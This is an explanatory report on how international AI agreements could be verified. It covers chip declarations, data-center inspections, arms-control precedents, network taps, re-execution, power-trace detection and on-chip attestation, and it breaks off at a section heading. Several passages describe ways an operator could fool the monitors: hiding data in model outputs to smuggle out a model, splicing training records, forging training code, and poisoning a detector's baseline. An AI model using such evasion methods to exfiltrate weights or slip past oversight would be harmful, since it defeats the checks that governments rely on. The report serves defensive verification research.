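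Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will host evaluators from several independent organizations, who will see much of what its internal risk teams see. The evaluators will monitor, among other things, how much of its AI research is done by AI and how it allocates its compute. With that access, they could probably check a loss limit at a willing company. To reassure a rival government, they would also have to win its trust and show that nobody was training a better model in secret.

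### Checks as part of the agreement

The British government plans to negotiate checks as part of a wider agreement. In a statement on November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The 2027 date applies to the diplomacy, not to any verification tool. Governments could begin exchanging incident reports with little new technology, but inspectors could not check a promise of human control until the parties had defined what such control requires.

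Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint would also serve the self-interest of both the United States and China. If they are right, the amount of verification needed depends on why restraint benefits each state. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, a race is worth 1, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0.

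If racing alone is worth 4, each state is tempted to cheat. If getting caught would restart the race, and the chance of getting caught is *d*, cheating is worth 4 − 3*d* on average, so restraint is better when *d* is above one third. But if racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the state might lose control of its own system, neither state wants to cheat on a restrained rival. Each will hold back if it is more than 50% confident that the other is doing the same. The two might then need only reassurance, which intelligence agencies could perhaps provide before better verification tools were ready. These payoffs are illustrative, and governments may disagree about which case they are in.

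Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited, but IFP considers no AI verification technology mature. Both could be right if auditors mainly examine the records and procedures of cooperative companies. The two claims would be harder to reconcile if auditors had to work out what a hostile state's chips were computing.

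### Limits that begin at once

Other designs don't wait for new tools. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of any AI development above a compute threshold and let a network of national AI safety institutes pause that development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would begin with measures that states can implement immediately and adapt as research advances. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, likewise includes best-guess thresholds, to be revised after further study.

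Four of the five proposals discussed before these two designs give verification a role. Only Anthropic and IFP make it a condition for some kind of international slowdown, and neither states a standard verification tools must meet or a date for meeting it.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Role of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's essay | Frontier AI development | Condition for a meaningful slowdown; no standard or date |
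| IFP | Automated AI research above risk thresholds, if government later decides to act | Condition for targeted international limits; a consortium would set goals and dates |
| Altman and Brockman | Capability relative to people | No checker named |
| Manchester Compact | AI outside human control | Independent checks within an agreement that Britain will seek in 2027 |
| Martin and Kelly | Frontier AI development and deployment | Constraints that outsiders can verify and audit |
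| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Development above a compute threshold | Audits, starting with measures available now |

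## How soon declarations and data-center inspections could begin

Written declarations, sales records, electricity bills and human inspectors are all available today, so a limit that needs only these doesn't have to wait for new devices. It still takes time to get from a political decision to a working regime of declarations and inspections, and most of that time goes to negotiation, recruitment and arguments over access.

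In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) called inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI companies "access-dependent" because the suspected country has to let the inspectors in. How intrusive these visits are depends on what governments will tolerate, and a government can end them by refusing entry.

### From a definition to a list of chips

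The parties first have to decide which buildings the agreement covers. A threshold in chips or electrical capacity would be the simplest to apply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s. A lower threshold would cover many more sites. The parties also have to decide whether neighboring buildings count as one site and whether chips in a warehouse count.

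Arms control treaties avoid some of these disputes with counting rules. Under the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, a launch canister for certain missiles counted as a complete missile unless its owner could prove otherwise, according to the text on the Federation of American Scientists website. An AI agreement could count every server built for eight AI chips as holding eight, unless the operator opened it to show that it held fewer. This rule would sometimes overcount, but inspectors could apply it on their first day.

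Operators would then declare each site's location, owner, users, chip models, serial numbers, network layout and power capacity. The Chemical Weapons Convention required comparable detail within 30 days. According to the OPCW's *Article III* page, each state had to report the precise location and a detailed inventory of its chemical weapons, as well as any production facility it had owned since 1946.

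Only 31 of 87 states met that deadline, according to the first annual report of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (*Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention*, 1998). Eight months after the convention entered into force, 73 of 105 had declared, and many of the declarations were incomplete. The Arms Control Association gives the United States as an example.

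AI operators should find the task easier, since their chips are recent purchases and a few companies own most of them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Governments could check declarations against the records of chipmakers, which depend on a few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

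Suppose those records show that a country received a million H100s, but its operators declare 930,000. The missing 70,000 may be broken, in storage or resold abroad. Running together at 40% utilization, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks, so inspectors couldn't dismiss a 7% gap as a clerical error. Sales records are least helpful for chips that changed hands after the first sale.

Electricity records provide another check. At roughly one kilowatt per H100, 30,000 chips would draw about 30 megawatts, so an operator who declares that many but draws 50 megawatts has to explain the other 20. A low reading is weaker evidence, because idle chips use less power. Finding undeclared sites is a separate and harder problem.

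### What an inspector can see

In a baseline inspection, inspectors compare the declaration with what is in the building, which they can do with existing technology. They can count racks, open servers and read serial numbers. They can follow the network cables to see how many chips could work together on one job. They can also use the capacity of the transformers and cooling equipment to estimate how many chips the site could run at once.

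They don't have to open every server either. If 5% of the servers hold chips that differ from the declaration, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them 95% of the time:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

If only 1% are false, the same sample has a 45% chance of including one. The inspectors, not the operator, must choose the sample and be able to enter every room.

Inspectors visiting a data center can't see whether its chips are training a model, or which one, because servers look the same whatever they are computing. Wasil and colleagues thought inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect a forbidden training run, and warned that a violator might doctor the logs. Inspectors can still rule out some uses. A group of chips with no fast connections to other chips is poorly suited to large-scale training, and tamper-evident seals would show whether anyone had rewired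 it since the last visit.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspectors can close most of this gap. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to code, messages, work logs and records of chip use, and could question employees. Most AI companies already collect much of this information for their own purposes. Inspectors could use AI agents to search it for violations, which would let them enforce quite specific rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

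To hide a large training run from such inspectors, a company would have to falsify its code, messages and chip records consistently, and its staff would have to keep quiet. That would be very hard for a commercial lab with thousands of employees, but easier for a secret military project, which could keep its work out of the company's records from the start. AI Frontiers proposes looking for such projects by comparing chip sales with declared chips and checking satellite images and electricity use.

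The proposal also makes no attempt to protect secrets. AI Frontiers argues that rival states can already steal most AI secrets through hacking and bribery. But a government may not want to hand over in a week what a rival might need years to steal, and Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that such a government would refuse the deal. In the early days of chemical inspections, a US intelligence official told the Arms Control Association that there had been no known attempts to use them to steal commercial or security secrets. This is mildly reassuring, but those inspectors did not have access to anything like a company's entire code base.

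If the parties reject that much access, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest a cruder fallback in which operators would switch off any chips whose work inspectors couldn't verify, and inspectors would check that those chips stayed off.

### Between visits

Chemical weapons inspectors can leave instruments and seals at the sites they inspect. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets the inspected state examine any of the instruments, which helps ease fears of spying. If the readings look wrong, the inspectorate must immediately find out whether the equipment has failed or something has happened at the facility, and visit if necessary. Data-center inspectors could similarly install cameras at the loading docks, seals on network cabinets and meters on the power supply.

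Inspectors also need to be able to return at short notice. The convention's rules require at least 72 hours' warning for an initial inspection and 24 hours for later ones. A day is probably too short to remove 10,000 chips without leaving traces, but it is long enough to stop a training run and delete the files. Short-notice visits are therefore much better for checking how many chips a site has than for checking whether it follows rules on their use.

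The INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, then 10. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed 18 a year, according to the US Department of Defense. Ten were for bases with missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight for other declared or formerly declared facilities. If an AI agreement allowed 20 random visits a year to 300 data centers, each center would have about a 7% chance of being inspected that year. Inspectors would do better to concentrate on the largest sites and those with suspicious records.

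### How quickly earlier treaties started

Once a treaty is in force, its inspection deadlines are usually short. Getting to that point can take much longer.

| Regime | Time before entry into force | Declarations due after entry into force | Inspections after entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 6 months from signature, after earlier negotiations | 30 days | Baseline from day 30 to day 90 |
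| New START | 21 months from the start of formal talks | 45 days | From day 60 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 29 years from the first talks | 30 days | "Promptly" after declaration; the first began on day 33 |
| IAEA safeguards | Up to 18 months to negotiate each state's agreement | 30 days from the end of the month | Agency may start at once; detailed arrangements due within 90 days |

The American and Soviet leaders signed the INF Treaty on December 8, 1987, and it entered into force on June 1, 1988. Inspectors visited every declared facility during the baseline period, according to the US government's International Information Programs. The treaty allowed each side to set up a permanent monitoring system at one of the other's missile plants within six months. Over 13 years, the United States carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successors carried out 540.

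New START took longer to negotiate and ratify than to put into operation. Formal talks began on April 24, 2009, the presidents signed the treaty on April 8, 2010, and it entered into force on February 5, 2011. According to a US fact sheet in Defence IQ's *Arms Control and International Security*, the two sides then had 45 days to exchange databases and could begin inspections from day 60. That was about two years after the presidents' announcement on April 1, 2009. The two sides had until 2018 to meet the treaty's limits, so inspections could begin almost seven years before the limits applied in full.

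The Chemical Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent because it took almost three decades to negotiate and bring into force. Talks began in 1968, negotiators finished the text in 1992, and the convention entered into force on April 29, 1997, after 65 states had ratified it, according to Fandom's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Inspections then began quickly, with the first starting on June 1, according to the OPCW's director-general. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, counted 30 inspections that month. By the end of the year, inspectors had completed 125 in 22 countries and found errors in some declarations.

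States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty have up to 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, according to an IAEA booklet. Under the agency's model text, posted on the Federation of American Scientists website, the state should submit a first report on nuclear material within about a month or two of the agreement taking effect. The state and the agency should also make every effort to settle the detailed procedures within 90 days.

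These quick starts depended on earlier preparation. Each side in the INF Treaty had to hand over its list of proposed inspectors one day after entry into force, according to the inspection protocol on the Federation of American Scientists website, so it must have chosen them beforehand. The treaty came with an inventory of both sides' missiles as of November 1, 1987. A preparatory commission drafted many of the OPCW's rules before the organization existed. New START followed an earlier treaty that also had inspections and had expired only in December 2009. An AI inspectorate that began on the day of signature would have none of this preparation.

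### How many inspectors

Suppose an agreement covers 300 large data centers, and a team of eight spends five days at each:

300 sites × 8 inspectors × 5 days = 12,000 inspector-days

If each inspector can spend 120 days a year in the field, 100 inspectors could visit every site once a year. These figures are illustrative. Epoch AI's map of large AI data centers doesn't show how many sites there are, because it covers only about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. But if each of the 20.2 million chips counts as one H100, they could fill at most about 2,000 sites of 10,000 chips or more. Inspecting that many sites on the same schedule would take about 670 inspectors.

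The OPCW's first year suggests that 12,000 inspector-days a year is a manageable load. Its inspectors recorded 7,565 in seven months of inspections in 1997, an annual rate of about 13,000. The organization doubled its staff to 350 over the same period, though many were not inspectors. Baker's rough calculations in 2023 suggested that the cost of inspecting AI data centers would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear inspections.

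A faster baseline would cost more because it would require more inspectors. The regime would need 300 inspectors instead of 100 to finish in 60 days, as the INF Treaty required, if each spent 40 of those days in the field. It could borrow staff from national agencies for the first round, or inspect the largest sites first and take longer to complete the rest.

Keeping inspectors on site permanently takes far more staff than periodic visits. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recall that 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. That is 10,950 inspector-days a year at one site, nearly as many as the whole round of visits to 300 data centers. In 1997, the OPCW spent 61% of its inspector-days watching the United States destroy chemical weapons at a few plants.

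Large inspectorates therefore have good reason to rely on instruments, and they have done so under past treaties. A June 2026 analysis by Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom states send to check on each other. The IAEA, for example, has cameras and seals that work around the clock, and carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

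The choice of inspectors depended heavily on how many states took part. Bilateral treaties used inspectors from the parties themselves 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47% of the time. An agreement between only the United States and China would therefore probably start with inspectors from the two governments, as the INF Treaty did. These figures describe what states have chosen and don't measure whether remote monitoring catches more violations.

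Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organization for a multilateral AI treaty. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically. Under existing treaties, a state usually has to request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator, and states have been reluctant to do so when the suspect has a powerful ally.

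The comparison between AI verification and arms control has limits. A chemical test can detect sarin, which has no civilian use, but the same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures.

Recruitment is another difficulty. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Data-center technicians can count chips and trace cables, so not every inspector needs to be a senior engineer. If 25 of the 100 inspectors earned $500,000 and the rest $130,000, the payroll would be about $22 million a year, which is small compared with the billions that clusters cost. Keeping the engineers may be harder than paying them. The OPCW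 limits its staff to seven years of service, and according to the Alva Myrdal analysis, that rule causes a steady loss of expertise.

### Estimates and the politics they assume

Advocates of early inspections say more about feasibility than about dates. AI Frontiers gives no figure in months but says whole-lab inspection could probably start rapidly after a political shock. That estimate assumes that the United States and China would both come to see unchecked AI development as a threat to themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten assess technical feasibility but not the legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes that are likely to cause most of the delay. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets deadlines, but countries could miss them, as some did with chemical weapons declarations.

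A rough estimate based on past treaties is that Washington and Beijing could exchange declarations in one to two months and begin inspections within about two. This assumes that they had already agreed on the terms, put them into effect at signature and had trained inspectors ready. Permanent monitoring equipment at the main sites might take six months to install, and a first full round of inspections by 100 inspectors would take a year. If the two governments still had to negotiate and ratify a treaty, New START's two-year timeline would be a better guide, though perhaps an optimistic one, because the United States and Russia had already inspected each other's weapons. A treaty that needed dozens of ratifications to take effect could take far longer.

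Governments can do some of this work before they agree on any limit. Baker recommended in 2023 that they build a small, incomplete system first, with the legal authority to expand it quickly. Nuclear verification grew this way. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A trial at a few willing data centers could train the first inspectors and expose flaws in the counting rules during negotiations.

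## Checking what a data center computes with added equipment

Counting a data center's chips doesn't reveal what they compute. Retrofit devices could help. They are monitoring equipment, such as network taps and power meters, that technicians install outside the chips in existing data centers. They are meant to provide workload attestation, which is evidence that outsiders can use to check what a set of chips computed. Unlike functions built into the chip, they could cover hardware that is already in use and that inspectors don't trust.

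*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the whole procedure. It assumes that the operator's government may be colluding with all its companies to break the rules, and that the inspectors' government may be trying to steal the operator's models.

### Recording the work and running it again

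The procedure starts with network taps, which copy the data passing between chips. A large model runs on many chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so this traffic reveals a good deal about what the chips are computing.

Taps closer to the chip capture more but are harder to install. Baker and colleagues think it would be very difficult to tap the links between individual chips, or between a chip and its memory. Those links carry terabytes of data a second, and their designs are often proprietary. Links between servers carry roughly a tenth as much and follow more open standards. But Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap between racks of servers misses any traffic that stays inside a rack. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator also has to make the keys available for the check.

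The tap turns each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. The same data always produces the same hash, any change produces a different one, and nobody can reconstruct the data by running the calculation backward. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic records. This commits the operator to one version of those records before it knows which parts the inspectors will check.

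Inspectors then choose segments at random, and the operator sends the matching records to a cluster that both sides trust. The cluster recomputes the hash to confirm that these are the records that passed through the tap, then reruns the declared work and compares the results. It checks inference by feeding the same prompts to the same model, and training by starting from one saved copy of the model and testing whether the declared data and code produce the next one.

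Two rivals could share such a cluster if each controlled a different part of its security. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply and run the machines, while the operator guards the room, blocks radio signals and stops anyone from taking out a storage device. Only a short report in an agreed format leaves the building. Cankaya also suggests repeating the checks on several different machines, so that one compromised machine couldn't decide the result.

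### Why two honest runs can differ

The same program can give slightly different results on two runs even when the operator is honest, because computers round after each step and the order of the steps can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds away each 0.4 and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. AI chips do enormous numbers of additions, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they are handling at once. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words a chatbot picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

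The trusted cluster may therefore have to accept results that are merely close, which gives a cheat somewhere to hide information. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that an operator could still hide about 0.1 bits in each token of a chatbot's answers. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to

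200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer.

The best remedy is to make runs exactly repeatable. Many inference systems already give identical results if the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests stay the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that keeps results identical even when the number of requests changes, reportedly with little loss of speed. If operators had to log all their settings, inspectors could require a rerun to match the original results exactly.

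But an exact match requires the same kind of chip, and the inspectors may not trust its manufacturer. They could imitate the chip in software, although an expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs around 10,000 times as much as using the real one. Cankaya and colleagues suggest using the untrusted chips but controlling everything that goes in and out of them.

### How many segments to check

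Inspectors can re-run only a small part of the work, but random sampling helps here just as it does when they open servers. If a share *f* of the segments is undeclared and inspectors re-run *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 1% of segments are undeclared, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. The total number of segments hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a huge data center as for a small one. Catching a smaller share takes more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 would catch misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence.

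In a data center with 100,000 H100s, 1% of the capacity is 1,000 chips, which at 40% utilization would need a year to perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. A few hundred checks could therefore, in principle, rule out a large hidden run at a known site. A violation would also have to escape every round of checks. If inspectors had only a 10% chance of catching it each week, it would have about a 25% chance of going undetected for 13 weeks.

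These figures are optimistic because they hold only if every computation leaves a record that inspectors might draw and a re-run always exposes a false segment. A secret run that the taps missed would leave no record to draw. If re-runs exposed false segments only half the time, the chance of success with 300 checks would fall from 95% to 78%.

An operator could also cheat with very few false segments. Baker and colleagues discuss "glue-ing" attacks, in which an operator joins records from different training runs and presents them as one run. Only the segments where the records join are false. If one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 random checks would find it just 3% of the time. Inspectors would do better to run a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the model's parameters.

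Other attacks could go undetected even in a perfect re-run. An operator might submit "training" code that copies finished parameters hidden in the data. The trusted cluster would run the code and get the expected result. Shuffling the training data in a verifiably random way makes this kind of forgery much harder, as does checking that the model has memorized data it was just trained on. But researchers have done only limited testing of these defenses. Shuffling also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as often happens in reinforcement learning.

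The formula also doesn't account for false alarms. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed the comparison because of a hardware fault, a round of 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. A government that treated every mismatch as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, but dismissing mismatches would give cheats an easy excuse. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

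### Accounting for the remaining chip time

A successful re-run shows that the operator did the declared work, but the same chips might have done something else as well. Inspectors can look for this by comparing the time the chips were active with the time that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Suppose power meters show that 100,000 H100s were active for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours, and the operator declares work totaling 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilization, that work would take 50 million chip-hours. The other 22 million would be enough for a hidden run of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the operator could reply that its chips achieved only 28% utilization, which would account for all 72 million. Inspectors therefore need a good estimate of how efficiently each kind of work can run. Baker and colleagues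 report that utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%.

Energy use provides a second estimate, but it isn't simple to interpret because the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy depends on the number format, the temperature and how much data it moves. Tracking how power use changes from moment to moment is more promising, since training and inference produce different patterns.

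In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether undeclared training on one Nvidia H200 chip could be detected from the current it draws. A sensor clamped to the power supply recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson trained a detector only on the declared work, which was inference and idling, and had it flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When monitoring continuously, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

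Earlier detectors learned from examples of training instead. Kimpson reports that two of them were 97% and 98% accurate, but that one caught only 43% of the training when an operator used a disguise that wasn't among its examples. A detector that learns only from permitted work doesn't need examples of disguises, but it can't distinguish training from a harmless program that the operator forgot to declare.

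An operator could defeat this detector by corrupting the recordings of declared work. Kimpson put 18 windows of training, a minute and a half, into the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed the hardest disguised run entirely, with no sign that it had failed. It still flagged ordinary, undisguised training, so a simple test wouldn't have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to watch the operator make the recordings and have them repeated on different days because patterns drift.

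The experiment was also far smaller than a real data center, using one chip and a model with 168 million parameters. The disguises didn't adapt to the detector. The monitoring test included only about half an hour of declared inference, which is too little to establish how often false alarms would occur at a busy site.

### What memory wipes add

An operator could keep an undeclared model in a chip's memory and switch to it between checks. To rule this out, inspectors could fill the memory with random data and ask for all of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so an operator that had kept 100 gigabytes of something else would have no room for 100 gigabytes of the test data. Inspectors would also have to make sure the operator couldn't store the excess on another machine.

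A wipe shows what was in memory at one moment, but the operator could load a forbidden model a minute later. It is therefore most useful combined with taps, which would record whatever entered the memory afterward. Baker and colleagues suggest that the taps might be able to send the random data. Inspectors could also use the method to check that most of the memory holds a particular approved model.

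### A gateway that neither side has to trust

The June 2026 design by Cankaya and colleagues covers one part of this system in detail, a "Secure Gateway Device." It would sit on every cable between a data center's computers and the outside world and hash the content of everything that enters or leaves. The device is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of a secret computation out. It couldn't directly prevent the computation itself, because it wouldn't record traffic between the chips.

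Operators could hide messages in how they send data as well as in its content, for example by choosing particular port numbers or varying the gaps between packets. The gateway would overwrite details such as port numbers with random numbers and release packets on a fixed schedule. Whoever chose the random numbers could hide a message in those too, so each side would commit to its own number before seeing the other's, and the gateway would combine them.

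Passive splitters, which only divide the light in an optical fiber, would give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The operator could confirm that the inspectors receive only correct hashes, and the inspectors could confirm that nobody has altered the hashes, without either side having to trust the other's processors.

Hashes can still reveal secrets if they cover too little text. If each hash covered only one token, inspectors could hash every token in the model's vocabulary, typically about 200,000, and look up which token produced each hash. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose hashing at least ten tokens at a time.

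The costs look manageable. A data center with 100,000 chips would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of records a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of what the data center costs. That estimate assumes a very inefficient data format, so the real figure could be much lower. The components are already on the market, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

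However, they had not built one when they published the design. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built hardware that filters traffic at that speed, so engineers can probably close the gap. The design also assumes that data can leave only through the gateway, but an operator might send signals through radio waves, power lines or even heat. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes blocking such routes with enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections, and estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the cluster.

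### The first pilots

Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 workshop participants mostly agreed on the basic design of a first version, which would combine retrofit devices with a verification cluster that lets very little information out.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot of this kind on a rack of Nvidia H200s. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method for checking inference despite small numerical differences. Amodo is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wipes. The firm hopes these tools will eventually prove claims such as "these chips are only doing inference" or "this model is the one that passed the tests."

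The startup Lucid Computing is concentrating on hostile testing. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes its project to fit monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute. The equipment will check where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded, partly using security features inside the chips. The institute's red team, experts who try to break the system, will choose its attacks without showing Lucid the plan. It will try to forge power readings, open hidden network routes and tamper with the hardware. The partners have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

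One target is to estimate computing work from power use to within 10%. That would be useful on 16 chips, but in a data center with 100,000 H100s, a 10% error equals the work of 10,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than ten months. Lucid Computing acknowledges that nobody has solved scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that its system is not "treaty-grade".

The project should last 18 months, so it should end in the first half of 2028 if it began in the second half of 2026. Lucid also cites an assessment of the field in which Amodo found significant progress on the algorithms but much less on turning them into working systems. Amodo rated physical security, the security of re-execution servers and the installation of taps as "not on track," and found that red-teaming of re-execution had not started.

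### "Within a few years"

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, contains the best-known estimate of how long all this will take. They conclude that it appears possible to verify rules on AI development and use in data centers "within a few years if serious efforts are made". They judge that such rules can't be verified today but could be after five years of such effort.

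One scheme they describe has two main requirements. States would have to build simple, specialized verification hardware and install it in data centers. They would also need a data center that both sides have verified, where they could analyze confidential records without exposing them. The hardware corresponds to the taps in Cankaya's draft, and the verified data center corresponds to the trusted cluster.

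Harack and colleagues tried to avoid wishful thinking by making four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing power can do.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

These assumptions make the technical conclusion more credible, because the scheme should also work under easier conditions. They don't make the estimate of "a few years" more certain, because that period depends on serious effort and may not begin until governments decide to make one.

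In the same month, Baker and colleagues listed open problems that would probably let a violator get around taps and sensors. The table compares that list with the work published since.

| Open problem in 2025 | State of the work in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Showing from tapped data that a cluster ran only the declared work | Cankaya proposes re-running random samples; Amodo is building a pilot |
| Suitable network taps | Cankaya and colleagues have a detailed design for the edge of a data center |
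| Clusters that both sides can secure | Amodo rates server security "not on track" |
| Detecting code and data that fool a re-run | Red-teaming has not started, according to Amodo |
| Predicting a workload's efficiency and power pattern | Kimpson recorded reliable patterns on one chip |
| Suitable power sensors | A clamp-on sensor worked on one chip |
| Tamper-proof server enclosures | MIRI proposes cheap enclosures backed by sensors and inspections |

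The two reports are compatible, but they are not fully independent because they share an author, Miles Brundage. One describes what serious effort could achieve, and the other lists what that effort would have to include. Researchers have since made progress on most of the list, but mainly through designs and small experiments. The biggest gap is in testing complete systems against skilled attackers.

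Installation could also take a long time. Baker and colleagues think precise monitoring might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, or about 20 million devices for today's frontier chips. One device per eight-chip server would require 2.5 million, and one per rack would require fewer still, but with larger errors. Cankaya makes it a design requirement that operators can deploy the equipment in weeks or months, but nobody has shown that this is achievable at this scale.

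As a rough illustration, suppose Lucid's tests succeed in early 2028, tests on a full-size cluster take another year, and manufacture and installation take one more. The equipment would then be in place in early 2030, about five years after the Oxford Martin report. Governments could save time by ordering parts during the tests, but if the red team found a serious flaw, some of the work would have to start again.

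## Mechanisms built into AI chips

An AI chip could record its own work, so inspectors wouldn't have to reconstruct it from network traffic and power readings. This function could be built into the chip's circuits or its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Baker and colleagues think such on-chip mechanisms could eventually leave smaller margins of error than outside devices. Leading AI chips already have some of the necessary features because cloud customers want to protect their data, but chipmakers didn't design those features to settle disputes between rival states.

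### What chips on the market can do

Secure boot controls which firmware a chip will run. The manufacturer signs each version with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature every time it starts. If anyone has altered the firmware, the signature no longer matches and the chip won't load it. Many devices also have rollback protection, which stops an operator from reinstalling an older version with a known flaw.

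Confidential Computing uses the processor to isolate a running program and its data so that even the owner of the machine can't read them. It also provides attestation, a report of the chip's firmware and settings that an outsider can check. The chip signs the report with a private key that the manufacturer fused into the chip. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the company offers these features on its Hopper chips (which include the H100) and on the two later generations, Blackwell and Rubin.

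Scale used to be a serious obstacle. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) noted that Confidential Computing on AI chips didn't yet support work shared by several chips. Nvidia's Rubin system now extends Confidential Computing across a rack of 72 chips, which VentureBeat describes as a first. A training run on 100,000 chips would still span about 1,400 such racks, and inspectors would have to combine the reports from all of them.

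Attestation by itself shows only how a chip is set up. For workload attestation, which shows what the chip computed, the approved firmware would also have to record the chip's work. In a design by the researcher Shavit, firmware regularly saves a hash of the model's parameters. Inspectors choose some chips at random and check whether the operator's training records match the hashes.

Even a count of the different hashes would help distinguish training from running finished models. Training constantly changes a model's parameters, so it produces a stream of new hashes, while a chip that only runs a few finished models repeats the same few. The count isn't conclusive, since a company that serves thousands of customized models would also produce many hashes. A harder problem, which Baker and colleagues list as unsolved, is establishing what code a chip ran, and where the model and data were,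 despite an operator's attempts to disguise them.

### Counting operations on the chip

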